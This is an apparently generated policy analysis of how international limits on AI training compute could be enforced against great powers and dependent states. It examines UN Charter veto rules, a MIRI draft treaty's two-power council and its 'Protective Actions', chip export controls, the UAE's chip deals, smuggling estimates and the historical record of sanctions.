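# Enforcing AI limits against great powers and against small states

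## What it takes to enforce a limit on AI against a state

An AI limit is an agreed cap or ban on developing artificial intelligence above some level, usually set as an amount of computing. Companies train a large AI model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This computing is counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), so a treaty can forbid any training run that uses more than a set number.

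Proposed thresholds for training compute differ by a factor of a million. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Two of the drafts compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) go up to 10²⁷. One of the stricter drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that wants to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10²² upwards. Some models that existed when it was written had already used more compute than the ban would allow. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for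 example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Owners of chips would also have to move them into declared, monitored data centres, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s anywhere else. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that the field uses as its yardstick, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Proposals would apply the limit to every state because a partial limit only delays development. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before another developer did. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model runs on a few, and nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Later inspections therefore cannot undo the problem once one state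 has trained a dangerous system. Barnett allows that a few holdouts might be manageable through diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, but this assumes that they can be pressured.

No treaty imposing such limits is in force. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal of September 2025, sought an international political agreement on verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Governments have so far produced something softer. In September 2026 Finland and Norway led a group of 22 states in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation. The next day President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The day after that, executives of three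 AI companies briefed the UN Security Council amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and slip beyond human control, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Evidence about enforcement therefore has to come from older treaties, mostly on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

### Verification and enforcement

Verification means finding out whether a party is keeping to an agreement, while enforcement means stopping a violation or making the violator lose more than it gains. Inspectors can rarely do much about what they find, but they are the most visible part of arms control, so people easily confuse verification with enforcement.

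*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five security agreements, and even those with strong inspectorates have limited means of enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not secretly building nuclear weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does the same for chemical weapons. Both can send inspectors, but neither can impose sanctions or use force. The OPCW's members can suspend a violator's rights within the organisation and recommend collective measures, but both bodies have to go to the UN Security Council for anything binding.

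Domestic AI oversight has the same gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that none of the safety and evaluation institutes it covered had enforcement powers. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the verification and control measures in eight AI proposals, but their analysis stops at detecting a violation and does not specify how to respond to one.

A state can also violate a limit openly. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian nuclear arsenals, gave each side the right to inspect the other. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. The United States declared Russia in breach and revoked Russian inspectors' visas, but the inspections did not resume.

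### The chain from violation to penalty

Enforcement against a state takes five steps:

1. Detect the violation.
2. Establish it formally, so that other states accept it as a fact.
3. Decide on a response.
4. Impose a cost.
5. Withstand the retaliation.

A government tempted to cheat will consider how likely it is that every step of enforcement succeeds. Suppose each of the first four steps has an 80% chance of success once the previous step has succeeded. The chance of a penalty is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the penalty must be about 2.4 times the gain before cheating loses on average. If any step is certain to fail, no penalty is large enough to deter cheating.

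Detection needs a signal that the violator cannot hide. Satellites can identify a big data centre by its cooling equipment, and they reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten take that figure from a single open analysis, in which an image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Unfortunately, smaller sites can exceed the stricter thresholds. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, so a thousand of them running at 40% of peak would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. They would cost some $31 million at the 2025 price.

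Sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers can fill part of the gap. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for after a fuller search. Intelligence agencies may well do better than open research, but they have missed very large programmes before. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and then ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff. The West learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

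A formal finding of a violation requires a body with the right to inspect and a voting rule that the accused cannot block. A single intelligence service may be certain of a violation and still persuade nobody else. The process worked fairly well in Iran's case. An opposition group exposed the secret nuclear programme in 2002, IAEA inspectors found violations, and the agency reported Iran to the Security Council. The chemical weapons treaty has an even stronger rule on paper. Any member can request a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, called a challenge inspection, and the accused state cannot refuse. Only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's governing council can stop it.

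Under New START, a commission of American and Russian officials settled compliance questions by consensus, so neither country could officially be in breach without agreeing to it. Even the OPCW has been cautious with a great power. When the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, the organisation called the evidence "insufficiently substantiated" and opened no official inspection. An AI treaty would face this difficulty at military data centres, which Barnett expects states to be reluctant to open to inspection.

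### The decision and the veto

The Charter of the United Nations governs the decision step. Article 2(4) forbids the threat or use of force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence, but the Charter leaves two main ways to use force lawfully.

Any state may act in self-defence under Article 51, but only "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about how early the right begins. On the plain wording, a rival's training run is not an armed attack, so a government that bombed a data centre on its own authority would need a very broad reading of the article to justify the strike.

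The other way is through the Security Council, whose powers no other international body matches. Under Article 39, the Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. That list does not mention breaking an AI treaty, so the Council would have to call the forbidden training a threat to the peace. It could do so because the Charter does not define the phrase. Article 40 lets the Council call for provisional measures, such as a halt to the training while it deliberates. Article 41 covers penalties without armed force, including a complete break in trade and communications. If those would be inadequate, or have proved so, Article 42 allows action by air, sea or land forces. Article 25 obliges every UN member to carry out the Council's decisions.

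Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, a Security Council decision on anything beyond procedure needs the votes of nine of the fifteen members, including the concurring votes of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Any of the five can veto such a decision by voting against it.

The same paragraph requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only on decisions under Chapter VI (peaceful settlement of disputes) and Article 52(3) (settlement through regional bodies). Sanctions and force fall under Chapter VII, so a permanent member accused of breaking an AI limit could veto its own punishment.

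The obvious ways around the Security Council also depend on it. The General Assembly can suspend or expel a member only on the Council's recommendation (Articles 5 and 6). If a state loses a case at the International Court of Justice and ignores the judgment, the winner may turn to the Council, which decides whether to act (Article 94(2)). Regional organisations need the Council's authorisation for enforcement action (Article 53).

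A permanent member of the UN Security Council can also use its veto to protect an ally. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons. The OPCW suspended Syria's rights in 2021, but Wasil and colleagues recount that Russian vetoes and diplomatic protection helped leave the case largely unresolved. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) draws the same lesson from the nuclear treaties, where states with vetoes or nuclear weapons can shield themselves or their allies from referral and sanctions. A small state that a permanent member is willing to protect may therefore be as safe from Council action as that member is.

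A Security Council veto does not prevent states from jointly refusing to sell chips to a country, because Article 2(4) concerns force and refusing to sell is not a use of force. But without a Council decision, Article 25 does not oblige other states to take part. The refusal binds only the states that choose to join, and the target can buy from others.

### Costs, retaliation and nuclear weapons

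Even a Security Council resolution imposes no penalty on the violator until member states apply its sanctions at home. The penalty then has to outweigh what the violator expects to gain, and the violator must be unable to replace what it loses. In Iran's case, sanctions led to negotiations, but the promise to lift them mattered as much as the sanctions themselves. In the 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspections in return for relief. After the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, Iran kept to the terms at first, then cut back its compliance as the sanctions tightened.

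A great power that violates a limit on AI may suffer little material harm. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement between the NATO countries and China in which no party can switch off another's data centres. Finke expects that a great power's main reason to comply would then be to protect its reputation. A good reputation is worth most to a state that still gains from trading with the others, and Finke is unsure that a state with advanced AI would still gain from that trade.

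The last step requires the enforcers to withstand retaliation. A state under pressure can cut its own exports, launch cyberattacks or go to war, and the enforcers will continue only while they find the retaliation easier to bear than the violation. Nuclear weapons change this calculation most for military action, because a state whose nuclear forces would survive a first strike can answer an invasion or a bombing campaign by destroying its attacker's cities.

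Scher and colleagues assume that superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of human extinction, and a government that believed this might accept a risk of nuclear war to enforce a limit. Barnett similarly argues that leaders alarmed enough to restrain their own AI would probably be alarmed enough to enforce the limit on others. That seems right against a weak state. But threatening a nuclear-armed state works only if that state believes the threat. If it keeps training AI, it presumably doesn't share the fear that makes the threat rational, so it has good reason to suspect a bluff.

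A state with nuclear weapons can still be sanctioned. Russia has thousands of them and is under American sanctions, since hardly anyone would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over lost trade. But under Article 42 of the UN Charter, force is the last resort if sanctions fail, and a nuclear power knows that this option is not available against it.

### Great powers and dependent states

For questions of AI limits, a great power is a state that can block binding collective action against itself or answer it with unacceptable harm. The most important cases are the United States and China, which can do both and lead AI development. A dependent state, whatever its size, is one that would be hurt if others withdrew the chips, trade or protection it relies on. A rich country with enormous data centres full of imported chips is therefore a dependent state.

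Most countries are simply dependent on others, but some fit parts of both definitions. France has a Security Council veto and nuclear weapons, but buys its advanced chips abroad. North Korea has no veto and a tiny economy, but it left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003, built nuclear weapons, and is now very dangerous to attack.

Other states can complete all five steps against a dependent state that has no veto, no nuclear weapons and no patron willing to use either on its behalf. Against the United States or China, they can detect a violation and perhaps establish it, but they cannot get a binding decision, and they cannot back any penalty with force without losses they would not accept.

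Three proposals are meant to hold great powers to a limit by other means. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rival powers would deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Under reciprocal inspection, each side would check the other's data centres, much as Washington and Moscow checked each other's missiles, and would resume its own development if it caught the other cheating. Under a condominium, or joint rule, the United States and China would agree on the limits and get the rest of the world to comply.

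## How a draft treaty would handle the same violation by a small state and by the United States

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025 is detailed enough to test on a hypothetical case. Its fifteen articles include voting rules, deadlines in hours and days, and a list of penalties. Suppose credible evidence emerges of a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times what the ban allows, either in the United States or in a small member state that has no nuclear weapons and buys all its chips abroad.

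According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the institute's short guide to the agreement, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, the first of them OpenAI's GPT-4. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would finish a run of that size in about a month, and the chips would have cost about $310 million in 2025. The largest group of chips that the draft leaves unmonitored, 16 H100s, would need about 50 years. The violator therefore has to hide a big data centre or misuse one that it has declared.

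Article II requires other states to assume that any unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence, so they would not have to prove what the run was for. That assumption can lead to the harshest measures in the agreement.

### Who decides

Article III sets up two bodies. The Executive Council governs the agreement and has two members, the United States and China. It takes all "proactive" decisions by consensus, so either member can block them. The Coalition Technical Body tracks chips and monitors data centres day to day. The Council appoints and can recall its head, and either Council member can veto any of the body's decisions. Other member states have no vote, though the Council may invite some of them to its discussions.

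Under Article IV, American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must both approve training runs above 10²² FLOP in writing. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are banned, and the only exemption is for work that the head of the technical body considers safe, such as medical technology. Either Council member can veto that exemption.

Consensus works well before a violation. The ban is the default, so China can keep an American run illegal by withholding its consent. But once somebody has broken the ban, the same rule makes inaction the default, because a penalty also requires consensus and the United States can block it.

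Neither government is ready to staff such inspections. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) found that neither yet has an institution with both the technical skill to evaluate AI models and authority over national security.

### The run in a small state

Suppose Chinese intelligence spots an undeclared data centre in the small state. Under Article XI, China notifies that state of its concern, and the state has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself.

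China can also ask for a challenge inspection under Article X. The United States and China decide on the request, and the small state has no vote. Once the Council calls the inspection, the small state has 24 hours to open the site, and officials from other member states may meanwhile search anyone who leaves it. Both China and the small state must approve the inspectors. The technical body keeps lists of approved inspectors for this purpose, which should make it harder to stall by rejecting everyone.

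If the Council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions, meaning sabotage, seizure or military strikes. Inspectors could arrive about a week after the first complaint, while the run takes a month. Scher and colleagues chose such tight deadlines hoping that states would wait for a ruling before acting on their own.

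All of this requires the United States and China to agree. If the small state is a close ally of one of them, that ally can block the inspection, just as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can protect its allies there. But under the draft, only the United States and China have this veto, so France or Russia could not block an inspection of an ally.

### What Protective Actions allow

Article XII lets any member state act against a government or group, inside or outside the agreement, on credible evidence that the target is trying to build superintelligence or is about to try. The permitted measures include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizing chips, and military action to disable or destroy AI hardware. Except in emergencies, states should first try milder steps such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The article justifies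 these measures as self-defence under the UN Charter, a disputed interpretation.

The article also puts conditions on the use of force:

- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must limit harm to civilians where practical.
- The attacker may not use it as a pretext to take territory or overthrow a government.
- The attacker must publish a statement that names its targets and the conditions on which it will stop.
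- It must stop when the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ended, when the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the hardware, or when the attacker itself decides that the threat has passed.

Other member states promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation or retaliate against it. The Council reviews every action afterwards and can penalise a state that went too far.

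An attacker does not need the Council's permission beforehand. This makes little difference in the small state's case, because a Council recommendation would mean that both the United States and China supported the strike, and the small state could do little about it.

Similar treaties leave such threats implicit. Scher and colleagues spell them out because they think a clear threat deters better, and because written conditions may help prevent abuse. Their precedents include attacks on states that had no nuclear weapons: the Stuxnet cyberweapon, which the United States and Israel reportedly used to destroy Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010; the American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025; and the bombing of Iraq in 1998.

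### The run in the United States

If the same data centre were in Nevada and the United States had declared it, Chinese inspectors might already be there, since Article VII requires continuous on-site verification of how the chips are used. They might notice the run, and the technical body could order a pause, but the United States could then veto the order.

If the American site is undeclared, China needs a challenge inspection, which the United States can block under Article X. The inspection requires consensus, the United States holds one of the two votes, and no rule makes a Council member abstain when it is the accused.

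The United States might agree to an inspection to clear its name, but the Council would still need the American vote to make a finding under Article XI, order the surrender of chips, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. The draft has no separate voting rule for findings, so this assumes that they count as "proactive" decisions, which seems the natural reading. The Council could hardly be the neutral arbitrator MIRI suggests it might be in a dispute between its only two members.

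The violator may also finish training the model before the five days allowed for an explanation are up. The largest AI data centres hold more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, and one of them could complete the run in about three days.

China would still have its own intelligence. Article X commits the United States and China each to run independent verification, and the technical body must pass everything it learns to both, unfiltered. All members also promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote surveillance. China would therefore probably know far more about American data centres than it could without the agreement. It might be quite certain of the violation, but it could not get a formal finding to show other states.

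China would also keep the right to act alone. Article XII makes no exception for Council members, so the text would allow China to sabotage or even bomb the data centre in Nevada, and the United States would have promised in advance not to retaliate. Washington seems very unlikely to keep that promise, which covers only "measured" actions. The United States would judge for itself whether an attack on its territory was measured, and the Council could not settle the dispute because it would need both countries' votes.

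Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. This right therefore adds little to what China could do without a treaty, and the risk of war between two nuclear powers is the same with or without one.

If the United States violated the treaty, China could begin with trade restrictions or start a forbidden training run of its own. In a post about states that stay outside the agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that governments with their own hardware may abandon the limits and join the race if they doubt they can stop someone else's project. China would be in much the same position.

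The consensus rule also protects Council members when they use force. If the United States bombed a small state's data centre on thin evidence, the review under Article XII could not condemn the strike unless the United States agreed. The small state has an equal right to take Protective Actions against an American data centre, but that right may be of little practical use.

Both powers might also cheat at once. In a talk on an earlier draft, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) worried that the United States and China might each divert some chips to a secret project before monitors arrived. On a two-member Council, neither would be keen to demand an inspection, because the other might demand one in return, and nobody else could order one.

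### Changing the rules and leaving

China might also decide to tolerate the American run in exchange for one of its own. The technical body can change the compute thresholds if both Council members approve, so the United States and China could raise the ban's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and both continue their runs.

They could rewrite the articles themselves in the same way. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect as soon as the Council agrees on it. Other member states receive the text with an explanation. They can attend a review conference every three years and suggest their own amendments, but the Council can reject these. Scher and colleagues argue that the need for consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. That holds only if at least one of the two powers wants to keep the limits, because no other state can block a change that both want.

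Article XV lets a state withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a formula that Scher and colleagues took from older arms treaties. The state must give a year's notice. During that year, it must place its monitored chips and its chip-making equipment in custody approved by the Council, or make them permanently unusable. It can still face Protective Actions after it leaves.

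If the small state left the treaty, it would have to give up large-scale AI computing, since the remaining members would normally refuse to sell it new chips. The United States would have a vote on the custody of its own chips, and nobody could take them if it refused to hand them over.

According to the notes to the article, withdrawal is a difficult problem. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and the sanctions that followed did not stop its weapons programme. The notes suggest stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips, but the draft treaty does not include them.

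### Why the Council has only two seats

Scher and colleagues chose this design because they think no agreement can work unless both the United States and China join. They also expect the two countries to have the most say in practice, regardless of the treaty's text. A small Council can change the rules quickly, which matters because AI advances fast. Because the two governments distrust each other, each would want to check compliance with its own inspectors and spies rather than rely on an international agency. Scher and colleagues believe the two countries together have enough influence to bring in most others and to suppress dangerous projects in the rest.

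MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a defensive military alliance between former rivals who face an urgent common threat. The comparison helps explain why the draft has no working procedure against a Council member. Wartime allies rarely need a court to keep them fighting, because each fears the enemy. Similarly, the agreement should hold while the United States and China both fear superintelligence more than they fear each other. But an American run of 10²⁵ FLOP would suggest that the United States no longer fears superintelligence more than it fears China.

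France, Russia and the United Kingdom can veto a Security Council resolution against themselves, but they would have no veto on the treaty's two-member Council. If one of them joined the treaty and then broke the ban, the United States and China could order an inspection and find it in violation. Striking a nuclear power's data centres would still be extremely dangerous.

Scher and colleagues accept that permanent members of the UN Security Council, and other states with large economies or armed forces, will sign only if the agreement suits their interests. They leave negotiators to decide which states besides the United States and China get a seat on the treaty's own Council, which MIRI describes as American and Chinese "initially and perhaps ultimately". Under the consensus rule, each new member would have a veto.

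### A council that votes by majority

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the book, has the same compute thresholds as the two-power draft and nearly the same article on Protective Actions, but it gives power to an international agency whose members vote.

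| | Two-power draft | Book's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | The United States and China | 15 members: the five permanent members of the Security Council, plus ten elected for two-year terms |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing | The agency's silence for 30 days counts as approval, though it can ask for more time |
| Challenge inspection | Consensus | Majority |
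| Finding of a violation, and penalties | Consensus | Majority |
| Lasting change to the compute thresholds | Consensus | Majority |
| Amendment of the treaty | Consensus of the Council | All member states, with no vote against |

Under the book's rules, the case against the United States would get further. With all 15 members voting, eight votes would be enough to order the inspection in Nevada or to find a violation. The United States would have one vote and no veto. Even together, the five permanent members could not block a decision by voting against it. Nor could they block it by staying away, because the ten elected members would make a quorum. The United States could still object to the inspectors, since this draft also requires the inspected state to approve them.

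A majority vote could therefore produce a formal finding against a great power, which is impossible in a Council of two. The United States might still refuse an inspection, but doing so after losing the vote would look like an admission of guilt. States that wanted to impose sanctions would also have a common basis for them. Small states gain too, because they can win seats on the Council and any of them can block an amendment.

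But a majority of eight countries could also weaken the limits by raising the compute thresholds over the objections of both the United States and China. They could also send inspectors to sensitive sites in the United States and China, up to 20 times a year in each country, and vote to increase that number. Either government may never sign if it expects this, and the treaty would then leave out one of the two countries that lead AI development.

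There is also a legal obstacle. In *Enforcing Nuclear Disarmament*, Koplow (2016) considers a similar idea for a world without nuclear weapons, where a new body with no veto could order military sanctions. He points out that Article 103 of the UN Charter puts the Charter above other treaties, so states cannot bypass the Security Council just by setting up a rival body. The book's draft avoids part of this problem because its Council only recommends Protective Actions. The notes to its *Article XI* suggest that the Council could take its recommendations to the UN General Assembly and to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

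A great power would probably not accept majority voting. Security Council Report (2026), an organisation that follows the Council's work, expects the veto to survive for the foreseeable future, because all five permanent members would have to support any change. Governments that insist on a veto over ordinary sanctions are unlikely to give it up for inspections of their most valuable technology.

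If a great power did sign, it might well obey votes that did little harm to its interests. For example, it could let inspectors into an innocent site because refusing would only raise suspicion. It would have much less reason to obey an order to stop a run that it expected to give it a decisive lead. A government willing to break the treaty's central ban has presumably already accepted that most other countries will condemn it, so it would learn little from losing a vote 14 to 1. Russia stopped the inspections it had agreed to under New START, and the United States could not get them restarted. Similarly, the other 14 members could find the United States in violation, but they would still need a way to make it comply.

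## How small and dependent states can be made to comply

A coalition that wants a dependent state to keep to an AI limit can refuse to sell it chips, impose wider sanctions, or attack its data centres. The United States began restricting exports of AI chips systematically only in October 2022, so there is little evidence on how well such restrictions work. Governments have used sanctions and force for much longer, though never to enforce a limit on AI.

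### The chip supply chain

A few companies dominate each step of making an AI chip. The MIRI Technical Governance Team explains that American firms, mostly Nvidia, design the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of them in a couple of plants. To print the smallest circuits, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory the chips also need, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to avoid delays.

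China is trying to replicate every step of the chip supply chain, and progress is slow even with its resources. A dependent state has no realistic chance of doing the same. If the United States, China and their close allies all refused to sell to it, it could only smuggle chips or rent them abroad from a cloud company.

Cutting off a state's supply of chips can keep it from ever building a large cluster, but does little about one it already has. Those chips keep running, and although the MIRI team expects them to lose value as they wear out and become obsolete, that takes years, far longer than a forbidden training run.

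### How American export rules reach other countries

The United States claims control over many chips made outside its territory. Under its foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made chip falls under American export law if certain American technology, software or equipment was used to make it. The rule covers practically every advanced AI chip, because Nvidia and its competitors design with American software and TSMC's plants use American tools. TSMC may need permission from Washington to ship a chip from Taiwan to Malaysia. A company that ships without permission risks losing its American suppliers.

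In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system with countries sorted into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Policy then loosened in places. Since January 2026, for example, Washington has considered sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026).

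The United States tightened its chip export controls again on November 19, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule but requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau considers likely smuggling routes. Companies headquartered in the United States can still ship chips to their own data centres in these countries without a licence if the exporter reports the sale, so in practice an American cloud company can build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can.

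The rule also covers rented computing. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it uses chips subject to American export controls to provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40% of peak speed, those chips would take about 38 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty bans training. A treaty that strict would need a much lower threshold for rented computing.

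Washington has also threatened to impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on governments that tolerate evasion, or to lower their status in the American export system. It is too early to tell whether these threats will make governments police their own companies.

American officials could adapt much of this system to enforce an AI treaty. At present it controls who gets chips but does not cap the size of the models buyers train with them. Officials would have to write a cap into each licence, and somebody would have to check that buyers kept to it.

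### What the UAE gave up for chips

The United Arab Emirates is the best-documented case of a state changing its policy to get American chips. The country's national security adviser controls its leading AI company, G42, which used to have extensive links to Chinese firms. These included a stake in ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and equipment from Huawei, which is under American sanctions.

In November 2023 the New York Times reported on these links. Within weeks G42 announced it was dropping its Chinese suppliers, and its chief executive said, "We cannot work with both sides." According to Lim (2024), in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*, G42 also began to sell its Chinese stakes in exchange for assured access to American technology, including Nvidia chips. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company. A White House adviser later welcomed the deal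 because it had pushed out Huawei.

The chips took longer to arrive. Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024) reported that members of Congress feared G42 would give China a back door to American technology. The first exports under the partnership won approval in December 2024. In May 2025 the two governments agreed on a much larger scheme for 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, of which 400,000 would go to projects run by American firms, according to Middle East Eye.

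Fortune (2025) reported that Washington also made the UAE's access to chips depend on a pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects, about two and a half times the country's annual GDP. By then Microsoft had licences to ship more than 60,000 chips there.

In July 2026 the United States let the Emirati government and approved companies buy advanced chips without a licence. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) requires two Emirati AI companies to "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or apply again to keep their status. Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026) names G42 and its affiliate Core42 among the companies that no longer need licences. The UAE is the only country in its new export category that does not belong to the multilateral export control regimes.

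Access to chips clearly influenced G42's choice of partners. But the UAE gave up Chinese equipment and investments for something it wanted more, and giving up advanced AI itself would be much harder. The chips it gained are also the hardware that an AI treaty would restrict. Even the 100,000 chips a year outside American-run projects could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about three days if they were no faster than H100s.

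The United States has also used its leverage for purposes unrelated to AI safety. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) presents the July upgrade partly as recognition of Emirati support in Operation Epic Fury, the American war against Iran. If a treaty relied on American licences, an ally that was useful enough in a war might get chips despite a poor record on AI limits.

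The MIRI team proposes that the coalition offer small states access to its monitored computing clusters. This seems better than shipping them chips, because the coalition could withdraw access at once if a state cheated.

### How many chips get through

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases to estimate that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total computing power. The lower end is fairly solid, since indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000.

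Much of the smuggling seems to pass through Southeast Asia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Customs data often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap of over $3 billion is hard to explain without smuggling.

Singapore has begun to prosecute. In July 2026 it charged four firms with false representation over servers that went from American manufacturers to Singapore and then to Malaysia. The authorities seized assets worth S$56 million (Chua, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026). In November prosecutors brought 41 charges against a company director over 917 servers (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026). If each server held eight chips as fast as the H100, a common arrangement, the servers in that case could together perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about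 four days.

A thousand H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, and that is about 0.15% of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling to China. So export controls alone will not keep a determined state below that threshold. They are far more useful against a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 100,000 H100s about a month.

A small state would probably also find smuggling chips harder than Chinese companies have. China is a huge market near the main smuggling routes, and its government has had no reason to stop the trade. Under a treaty led by the United States and China, Chinese customs officers would be looking for them too.

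### How often sanctions work

A state that can get by without new chips may still need to sell oil, borrow money or import food. The best-known evidence on such wider sanctions is in the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Ann Elliott and Barbara Oegg. It covers 204 episodes that began between the First World War and 2000.

Each episode received two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target did what the sanctioning states wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. An episode counted as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more, which requires at least a 3 on both. A partial concession can therefore count as a success, and so can a case where force or diplomacy also helped.

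| Goal of the sanctions | Episodes | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| Regime change and democratisation | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| Stopping a military adventure | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Weakening the target's military | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 33 | 10 | 30% |
| All goals | 204 | 70 | 34% |

Most states have never trained a model anywhere near the proposed limits. For them, signing an AI treaty might be a modest change, and sanctions seeking modest changes have worked about half the time. A government that had staked its economy or security on advanced AI would see signing as a major change, and the odds of sanctions working would be closer to 30%.

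Robert Pape thinks even this is much too generous. His paper *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) accepts only five of the 40 successes among the 115 cases in the book's previous edition. Pape argued that force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others. In eight the target never made the concession, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were unclear. That leaves a success rate of about 4%.

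Elliott replied in 1998 that the dataset was never meant to show what sanctions achieve alone, since governments usually combine them with other pressure. The higher rate is a reasonable guide for small states, because a coalition can threaten them with force if sanctions fail. Pape's lower rate is more relevant where force is unthinkable.

Both counts may also understate the power of sanctions, because they mostly leave out threats that worked. A government that expects to give in eventually does better to give in before sanctions start, so the sanctions that go into force are aimed disproportionately at stubborn governments. Daniel Drezner found evidence of this in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), where American economic pressure got the most concessions at the threat stage. An AI treaty might then rarely need to impose its sanctions on small states, provided they believed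 the threat.

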